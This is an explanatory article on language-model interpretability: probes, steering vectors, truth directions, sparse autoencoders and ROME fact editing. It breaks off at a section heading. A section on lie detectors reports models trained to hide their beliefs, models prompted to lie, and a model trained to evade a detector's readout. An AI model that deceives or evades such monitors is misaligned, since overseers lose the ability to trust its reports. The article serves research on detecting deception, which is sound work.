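# How language models represent values and facts internally, and whether prompts reliably steer them

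## How researchers look for a concept inside a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a document or conversation, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. Computing these probabilities takes billions of multiplications and additions, and anyone who has the model's files can record the intermediate results. Interpretability researchers study these results. Some investigate whether any of them represent something a person would recognise, such as a stored fact, the truth of a sentence, a human value or a political leaning, and whether a written instruction changes the model's internal state or only its output.

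### From text to activations

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from Braun (2026), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, "cat" becomes 1777. A lookup table then turns that number into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers learned during training. From here on the model handles only vectors, one for each position in the text.

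These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta on which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, concentrate, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

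vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that the stream at any depth is the sum of everything the earlier parts contributed, so it makes sense to ask what any one part added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

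In these models, attention gives each position information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. Only the last token's activation can therefore contain information about the whole sentence, which is why Poulis and colleagues read the activation at the full stop that ends each statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023) had tested this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then used a technique called patching to replace single activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Swaps at the city's name pushed the model's output towards "TRUE". So did swaps over the statement's last word and full stop, even though the text there is identical in both prompts.

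### Base models, tuned models and prompts

A base model has only learned to predict text, so it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses, which makes it an instruction-tuned model, and often also on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Further training that shapes how the model behaves is called alignment training. It changes the model's weights, the numbers its layers compute with, which stay fixed while the model is in use.

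A system prompt is text that a model's deployer places before the user's text, usually to give standing instructions such as "stay neutral on political questions". Like any prompt, it adds tokens that later positions draw on through attention, but it does not change the model's weights. A prompt can therefore affect the output only by changing activations. The open question is whether the activations that change include the ones that represent the concept.

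### Finding a direction

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A single axis rarely corresponds to a single concept, so researchers look for a direction, at any angle through that space, that orders activations by how strongly the concept applies to their texts. They score an activation h on a direction w by multiplying each number in h by the corresponding number in w and adding up the products, which is written w·h.

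One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe. The researcher collects texts with labels (statements marked 1 for true and 0 for false, say), records the model's activation for each, and fits a simple classifier to them, usually logistic regression:

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any score to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and the constant b to make these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. The trained weights w are the direction. Poulis and colleagues use this formula, but they subtract the average activation first and leave out b.

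The other way, the difference in means, needs no training. Researchers average the activations for the true statements and for the false ones, then subtract one average from the other.

Suppose that activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Three true statements have activations (4, 2), (5, 4) and (6, 3), and three false ones have (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 3) and (2, 2), so the difference in means is d = (3, 1), and an activation (x, y) has the score 3x + y. The true statements score 14, 19 and 21, and the false ones score 4, 9 and 11. The point halfway between the two averages scores 13, so 13 is a natural boundary. A new statement with activation (2, 4) scores 3 × 2 + 4 = 10, which is on the false side.

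Researchers usually grade a direction by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true example scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. In the toy data, the true example scores higher in all nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1. Random guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC of 0 means that every false example scores higher than every true one. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, and in some early layers those probes had an AUROC close to 0 on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it.

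The difference in means is not always the best separator. In the toy data, the two numbers tend to rise together within each group for reasons unrelated to truth. Fisher's linear discriminant, the standard formula for the best separating direction, corrects for this shared variation by subtracting a little of the second number, which gives (5, −1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For (3, 1) and (5, −1) it is 0.87, an angle of about 30 degrees. With thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to right angles. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put the typical chance value at 0.02 for a model with 2,304 dimensions, so a cosine of 0.12 in that model is weak but probably more than noise.

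Marks and Tegmark saw the same tilt as a defect of logistic regression. If another concept's direction overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe away from that concept to classify better, so the probe's weights no longer point in the truth direction.

### Changing the activations

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

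new activation = old activation + strength × direction

With a strength of 0.5, the statement at (2, 4) moves to (3.5, 4.5), and its score rises from 10 to 15, crossing the boundary at 13. This follows from arithmetic alone, so only an experiment can show whether the later layers now treat the false statement as true. The toy case gives a reason to doubt that they do, because the new point scores 13 along the other direction, below that direction's boundary of 15, and is still classified as false.

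Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions for reading and steering in three instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They tested each direction in a series that ran from close to the best separator to the plain difference in means. Because stronger steering disturbs everything a model does, they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed its predictions on neutral sentences equally. For reading, the best directions reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But when steering towards true answers, the best probe shifted the model's preference only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did. How much a researcher loses by steering with a probe depends on the concept. With positive and negative sentiment, the gap was much smaller, and the best probe steered about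 as well as the difference in means.

The opposite operation removes a direction. One computes the part of the activation that lies along d and subtracts it, a step that mathematicians call projection:

new activation = h − ((h·d) / (d·d)) × d

For (2, 4) this gives (2, 4) − (10/10) × (3, 1) = (−1, 3), which scores 0. If one does the same to all six training examples, the three true statements land on exactly the same points as the three false ones, and no classifier could tell them apart any more. Real activations seldom come out so clean. (A variant, affine concept editing, moves the score to a chosen neutral value instead of to zero.)

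Removing a direction also damages any other direction that overlaps with it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a second direction whose cosine similarity with the removed one is ρ keeps only 1 − ρ² of its squared length. This is three quarters at a cosine of 0.5 and less than a fifth at 0.9. A change in the model's behaviour after removal may therefore come from the loss of an overlapping concept.

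### Features without labels

Probes and differences in means can only find concepts for which a researcher has already written labels. A sparse autoencoder does without them. It is a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Training minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the numbers in the list)

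where the second term, weighted by λ, drives most entries to zero. Zhang and colleagues report that the list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation. The extra length is there because models seem to hold more concepts than they have dimensions, in directions that stand nearly but not quite at right angles to one another. Each entry in the list has its own direction, and the rebuilt activation is, apart from a constant, the sum of the active ones at their various strengths. These directions are sparse autoencoder features.

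A person still has to read the texts that activate a feature and decide what to call it, so human judgement comes in at the end instead of the beginning. The method also has technical problems. Some entries never activate, broad features can absorb narrower ones, and the rebuilt activation never matches the original exactly, so a model running on rebuilt activations may behave a little differently.

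### The assumption behind these methods

These methods assume that concepts are, at least roughly, directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. It goes back to word vectors, where the step from "women" to "men" was nearly the same as the step from "queen" to "king". Braun considers a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are approximately directions, well supported. He considers the strong version, that all or nearly all concepts are, almost certainly false for current language models.

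There are known exceptions to the simple picture in which each concept has a single direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) notes that days of the week and months of the year form circles in some models, and no single direction captures a circle. Braun also cites experiments on small recurrent networks in which activations at different distances along one line represented different things, rather than different amounts of the same thing as the simple picture would predict.

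Yao and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is several hypotheses. A step from one group of activations to another and a rule for scoring an activation are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as a list of numbers. In the toy example, suppose the second number is recorded in units ten times smaller, so that every y becomes 10y. The step between the averages changes from (3, 1) to (3, 10), but the scoring rule has to change from (3, 1) to (3, 0.1) to keep the scores the same. So a successful probe is evidence that a concept can be read from the activations, but a claim about steering needs separate evidence.

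### Three questions for every case

If a probe achieves a high AUROC on texts outside its training set, the concept can, in a narrow sense, be read from the activations. But because activations have thousands of dimensions, the probe may pick up a pattern that reflects the labels more than the model. Researchers have devised control tasks and label-free searches to address this problem.

A nearly perfect probe can fail after a small change of wording, as the negated city statements show. Steering has the same weakness. Braun tested it on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older instruction-tuned model, and found some far easier to steer than others. Steering worked more reliably when the training examples gave similar directions, and when examples with the behaviour were well separated from those without it along the steering direction. He also derived directions for the same behaviour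 from seven types of prompt. These directions differed but steered about equally well, so it is hard to call any one of them the model's direction for that behaviour.

Only a causal test can show whether a model uses a concept found in its internal state. In such a test, researchers alter that state and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple class of networks that a clean separation between two kinds of input at one layer is necessary for the network to treat them differently, but not sufficient, because a later layer can map both to the same output.

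Galeone and colleagues ran such tests on Gemma 2-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, using questions on geography, science and culture, half about real things and half about invented ones. A difference-in-means direction separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Adding that direction should have made the model decline more questions about invented things, but the model declined fewer. In the same model, a direction they took from the output vocabulary detected whether an answer would be wrapped in formatting marks. Adding this direction removed the marks every time, while none of 100 random directions did.

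## How a model's own representation differs from a classifier trained on labels

A linear probe learns from human-written labels, so a high score may reflect those labels more than anything the language model represents. For example, a computer might correctly mark the statement "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" as false in several ways.

A text classifier uses only the words in a statement. After enough labelled examples, it may learn that "hyena" and "freshwater" rarely occur together in true statements. This process doesn't involve a language model, so the result isn't evidence about one.

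A probe reads the activation that a language model computes while processing a sentence, such as one about hyenas. That activation may encode whether the sentence matches what the model has stored about hyenas. It also contains information about topic, grammar and style, and training pushes the probe to use whatever best predicts the labels.

A model's own representation differs from a classifier trained on labels, or probe, because the model's later layers read the representation and it affects the output. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect models to represent truth in this way. Text that follows "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call the idea a misconception, while text that follows "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to turn to the other planets. A model that represents whether the last sentence was true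 can therefore predict the next one better. But a probe's accuracy cannot show that the model does this, because the probe plays no part in producing the output.

### A truth classifier and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true. For five topics, they wrote statements from a table of properties, making the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth, ChatGPT supplied well-known scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them. The researchers ran every statement through two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a classifier on the activations at the final token. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could combine the numbers in an activation in ways that a linear probe cannot.

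Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't rely on facts about one topic. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% using sentence representations from BERT, an older language model. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, also gave 54%. They concluded that language models have an internal representation of whether a statement is accurate.

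Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and found similar accuracy. Then they negated some of the test sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested classifiers at three of the last nine layers.

| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
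|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics, without negated sets | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 53–60% |
| Companies | Other topics | 72–77% |
| Negated company statements | Other topics, without negated sets | 43–56% |
| Negated company statements | All topics, plus negated scientific facts | 57–63% |

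About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 50%. A classifier that ignored the word "not" would be wrong on the negated form of every statement it had classified correctly, and would score about 18% on the negated facts. One that detected "true and contains no negation" would label every negated sentence false and score about 50%. The actual results fall between these two scores, so neither description fits exactly. The retrained classifiers are stronger evidence against a representation of truth, because they did little better than chance even though their training data included the labeled affirmative form of every test statement and hundreds of negated sentences on another topic.

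The example sentences Azaria and Mitchell printed could not have exposed the problem, because only two contain a negation ("Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress") and both are false.

Levinstein and Herrmann attribute the failure to a constraint on the training data. Researchers need labels that are beyond dispute, so they can only use settled facts, for which many other properties coincide with truth. The classifier may have learned to detect "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" or "true and written in the style of Wikipedia". They compare it to an image classifier trained only on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which then labels a cow on sand as a camel. Adding negated sentences to the training data removes one such coincidence, but removing all of them would require statements whose labels people dispute.

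Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute such failures to the language model instead. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe also made little difference in the more capable models. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, and they did not test LLaMA 30b. Still, their explanation fits other evidence. Poulis and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the reversal on negated city statements disappears by the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues (2024) attribute that reversal to a second direction that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers, so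 depth alone does not explain their result.

### Controls with random labels

A probe can also succeed by memorising. If its task is to tag words as nouns or verbs, it can learn that "walk" is usually a verb without drawing on anything the model computed about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the procedure in two steps. The researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, and then relabels the whole text so that each word always carries its random tag. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so in principle the probe can get them right only by memorising words. The measure is then

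selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a complex probe scores 97% with real tags and 92% with random ones, while a simple probe scores 96% and 71%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points for the complex probe and 25 for the simple one, so the simple probe's success is better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property and low selectivity as inconclusive.

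Others have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table can solve it without training, by returning the tag the word had in the training text or, for a new word, the most common tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially for all three probing methods tested when the trained language model was replaced with one whose weights were random. If the control measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, swapping the language model should have made little difference. Selectivity therefore depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

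Two controls show that a trained model's activations contain something that predicts truth labels, but they do not show that it is truth. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier reached 86.4% on its training data with the real labels but only 62.5% when they shuffled the labels, so memorising alone does not explain its accuracy. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, and their probes then had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 on statements about animals, against 1.0 with the trained weights. The activations may equally contain a pattern such as "true and contains no negation", and a probe that had found that pattern would pass both controls.

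### Erasing the information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses the information a probe can read. They erase a property, such as part of speech, from the model's representation, pass the remainder to the layer that predicts words, and measure how the predictions change. If the model was using the property, its predictions should get worse. In experiments that included BERT, they found that high probe accuracy did not imply that the model was using the property for its main task.

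Erasing a direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes tests much more directly than probe accuracy whether the model uses that direction, but the result can still be ambiguous. If a direction trained on settled facts mixes truth with common belief, erasing it damages both. A change in behaviour would then show that the model uses something along that direction, but not whether it is truth or common belief. An unchanged output is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information in a form that the erasure missed.

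### Searching without labels

If labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns and colleagues proposed such a method in 2022, Contrast-Consistent Search. It takes pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and looks for a probe whose outputs behave like probabilities of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann set out the quantity that training minimises, averaged over all pairs:

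loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ is the probe's output for the affirmative sentence and p⁻ its output for the negated one. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Without the second term, a probe could output 0.5 for every sentence with zero loss. With it, those outputs have a loss of 0.25, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.16, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes every output towards 0 or 1, even when the language model is uncertain, so the outputs cannot be read as the model's confidence.

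Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often above 80% and, on average, slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. Accuracy was 62% on GPT-J, the only model in their study with the now standard design that predicts text from left to right.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested the method on LLaMA 30b with plain sentences and their negations. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. The minimum possible accuracy is 50%, because the method does not identify which end of its scale means "true", so researchers score the answers both ways and keep the higher result. At the fourth-to-last layer, the average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, which shows that the probe was detecting the word "not". Burns and colleagues had foreseen this problem and rescaled the activations of affirmative and negated sentences separately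 to prevent it, but the rescaling did not work here.

Better rescaling might remove this shortcut, but the loss has many other solutions. With ten pairs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign 1 to one sentence in each pair and 0 to the other, and all of them have zero loss. One matches the truth and another is its exact reverse. A probe can only produce the assignments it can read from the activations, which rules out some of them but doesn't single out the true one. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point with probabilities. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1, so "true and commonly believed" is as consistent as "true". Farquhar and colleagues argued similarly in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition.

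Sparse autoencoders need neither labels nor a consistency rule, but someone still has to name their features. Researchers collect the texts on which a feature is most active, and a person or another language model describes what those texts have in common. Researchers can check the description by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. But if a feature is active on true sentences from encyclopaedias, "true statement" and "encyclopaedic style" both fit until someone tests the feature on texts that fit only one of them. The name is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong in the same way as a probe's label.

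### When a state would count as a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein, who had criticized truth probes, describe what a successful probe would have to find. They propose that an internal state is belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires that what we read from the model's internal state be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well, and true beliefs do this better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein also appeal to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret a speaker only by assuming that most of their beliefs are true. But accuracy is hard to defend as part of what a belief is, because a model trained on invented data could have beliefs that were nearly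 all false. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reasonableness might then be the better standard, but they prefer accuracy in ordinary cases because it is easier to test.

A probe can also extract accurate answers from a language model without identifying what the model believes. In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with a forecaster who asks his uncle about stock prices, knows that the uncle is always wrong, and reverses every answer. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but the uncle believes his own predictions and buys stocks based on them.

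Coherence requires the state to respect logic and meaning. If a statement scores as true, its negation should score as false, a paraphrase should get the same score, and the method should work on compound sentences. Some coherence seems necessary, because if "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" got very different scores, we would have no good way to say what the model believed. But people are not perfectly coherent either, so coherence can only be required to a degree, and the failure of Contrast-Consistent Search shows that coherence alone also admits states that are not beliefs.

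Uniformity is the easiest of the four requirements to give up. It requires that one way of reading the model's internal state work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement and grant that a model that tracked truth differently in different subjects would still, in some sense, have beliefs. Without uniformity, however, nobody could apply a probe to questions whose answers are unknown, where it would be most useful. The evidence for uniformity is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found different directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, and instructions can also change the direction. But a method that used the right direction for each kind of sentence could still count as uniform.

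A classifier can read information from a model that the model itself doesn't use. Use is therefore the hardest condition to drop when deciding whether a representation is the model's own, but it is also the hardest to test. Grammar gives a simple prediction. If one edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should be "is" more often and "are" less often. A belief has no such fixed effect, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would produce different outputs. Marks and Tegmark checked whether shifting an activation changed a model's verdict of true or false, which is evidence of use in one narrow task. Herrmann and Levinstein sketch a broader test, in which a model is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain while its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" is pushed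 towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation plays part of the role of a belief.

### Whether to speak of beliefs at all

Some researchers think the question itself is confused. Bender and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without any model of the world. Shanahan (2022) argues that a bare language model only predicts which words follow which. In his view, it can store knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does, but it "knows" things only in the figurative sense that Wikipedia does.

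Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses the goal with the means. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about companies to make one. Similarly, a system trained only to predict text may come to track truth because doing so improves its predictions. They regard whether it does as a largely empirical question, since some environments put little pressure on an agent to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all.

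*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how such pressure could arise. In a collection of news articles, 2.09% of the events mentioned were labeled certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, compared with the 0.044% expected if falsehoods were scattered at random. One falsehood in an article therefore makes another more likely, and a model can use this pattern.

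The researchers then trained small networks on sequences with two facts each, either both correct or both filled in at random. When the share of correct sequences is ρ and there are very many possible answers, working out whether the first fact is correct reduces the average prediction error on the second by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The uncertainty about whether a sequence is correct is 1 bit when half the sequences are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The networks first memorised the facts. Later in training, their activations began to separate true from false sequences along a line, and the networks used the difference to adjust their confidence in the next answer.

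These experiments rebut the claim that a text predictor could not be sensitive to truth, but they use a weak definition of truth. The true answer is the one that occurs most often with a given subject in the training data. For a model trained on human writing, the equivalent would be what people usually write, which is close to what people commonly believe. Critics suspect that probes detect this common belief.

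*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) looks for evidence of beliefs in models' behaviour by asking related questions and checking whether the answers agree. Larger models pass these checks more often, and the paper presents this as growing evidence that beliefs are a valid thing to study in language models. Consistent answers are evidence of coherence, but they don't show which internal state, if any, produces them.

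### Probes as lie detectors

Many probes fail the harder tests in more recent work. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes, including a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, on transformed statements and concludes that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, another property that can coincide with truth.

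Role-play makes it even harder to say what a probe should detect, because the probe might track either the facts or what the model's character believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes it tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods, particularly when the same character gave both correct and incorrect answers. The researchers call for training data that separates truth from the concepts that usually accompany it.

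To test a lie detector properly, researchers need cases where they know a model believes one thing and asserts another. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tries to supply some with 13 models trained to hide beliefs that he could verify in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also tested 31 other models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, that lied because a prompt told them to. On these prompted lies, all four of his detectors performed better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the performance of both activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities dropped sharply.

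Only a judge that read the chain of thought still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. Cooney notes that this score is partly an artefact, because he had selected beliefs that were visible in the chain of thought. He concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe. Developers also may not be able to rely on a detector that works today, since *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports a model trained to evade the detector's readout.

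Asking the model directly has also become a stronger alternative to training a classifier. In tests by Anthropic, models that classified their own statements as truthful or not reached an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which asked a model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT in 2023 whether statements were true, its answers were barely better than chance, so their classifier was compared with a much weaker baseline.

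## One stored fact: how it is recalled and edited

A language model given the text "The Space Needle is located in the city of" will usually continue with "Seattle". Nothing in the prompt names the city, so the answer must come from the model's weights. Researchers split such a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in the city of) and an answer (Seattle). They have tried to find which parts of the network supply the answer, and to replace that answer with another.

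Storing a fact in this sense is different from marking a statement as true. To complete the prompt, the model has to produce "Seattle". To judge the statement "The Space Needle is in Boston", it has to compare the city in the text with the one it would have produced. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small networks that memorised facts before they separated true from false. These networks make the comparison by adding the stored answer for a subject to the residual stream and subtracting the answer given in the text. When the two answers match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector. A normalisation step then scales the vector to a standard length, which magnifies whatever else it contains, including the prediction of the next fact.

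### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a method that runs the model on the same prompt several times to find the activations that matter for recall.

In a clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the model loses track of which building the prompt is about. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise of this kind lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, the researchers repeat the corrupted run but restore one saved activation, at one layer and one position. They measure

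indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of the activations that can restore the answer. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This effect at the subject's name was a new finding. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model predicts the next word from them.

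Feed-forward blocks seemed to be responsible for this effect. At the subject's last token, restoring their outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring activations in the lowest layers also lost its effect when the researchers held the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, but not when they held the attention outputs instead.

### Feed-forward blocks as memory

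A feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a simple non-linear function σ between them. Leaving out normalisation, it computes

k = σ(W_in x), then output = W k

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. The vector k is a key that identifies the subject, and multiplying it by W retrieves a value, a vector that carries what the model has stored about that subject. A single matrix can hold many such pairs, though only approximately once there are more of them than k has dimensions. (Many current models add a third matrix that acts as a gate, as Zhang and colleagues note.)

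If this account is right, changing one key's value should change one fact. Meng and colleagues tested it with a method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first need its key, k\*. They put short random texts in front of the name, record k at the name's last token each time, and average the results. Next they search for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. They then change the matrix in one step:

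W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The vector v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired value and the one W currently returns. C measures how strongly keys from ordinary text use each dimension, and it shifts the change away from the dimensions that other subjects use most.

Suppose that keys and values have two numbers each, and that W doubles the first and triples the second. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so W returns (2, 3), and the value for Paris is (2, 8). Suppose that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because other subjects use the first number more. Then C⁻¹k\* = (¼, 1) and Λ = (0, 5) / 1.25 = (0, 4). The edited matrix returns the value for Paris, (2, 8), for the Space Needle. For another subject with the key (1, 0), it returns (2, 1) instead of the original (2, 0). Without C it would have returned (2, 2.5), so C reduces the unwanted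 change but doesn't remove it.

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to identify the edited layer.

### How well the edit worked

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 false facts to insert into a model. Each comes with paraphrases of the prompt and similar subjects that the edit should leave alone. If an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, for instance, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The table gives the percentage of cases that Meng and colleagues counted as successes.

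| Model and method | New answer preferred, original prompt | New answer preferred, paraphrases | Correct answer still preferred, similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
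| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) either also changed the model's answers about similar subjects or failed when the prompt was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems, though it still had small side effects on similar subjects, of 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 points in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

An edit succeeds on these scores whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, which is easier than producing the right text. After the researchers edited GPT-2 XL to store the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model described him as collaborating with the physician Joseph Lister and inventing the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy and astrophysics, much as the unedited model had. The edit therefore carried over to new text about Curie without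 affecting Millikan, but the model also invented supporting details. Fifteen volunteers compared generated texts and found ROME's more consistent with the inserted fact than those from limited fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

Later tests under more realistic conditions have found lower success rates. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) applied single edits to a chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, and scored them both by the usual benchmark procedure and under conditions closer to real use. On CounterFact, ROME's success rate fell from 99.6% under the usual procedure to 83.6% under the more realistic conditions. On a set of ordinary questions, it fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, and on paraphrases of those questions from 74.4% to 41.1%.

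### Three steps of recall

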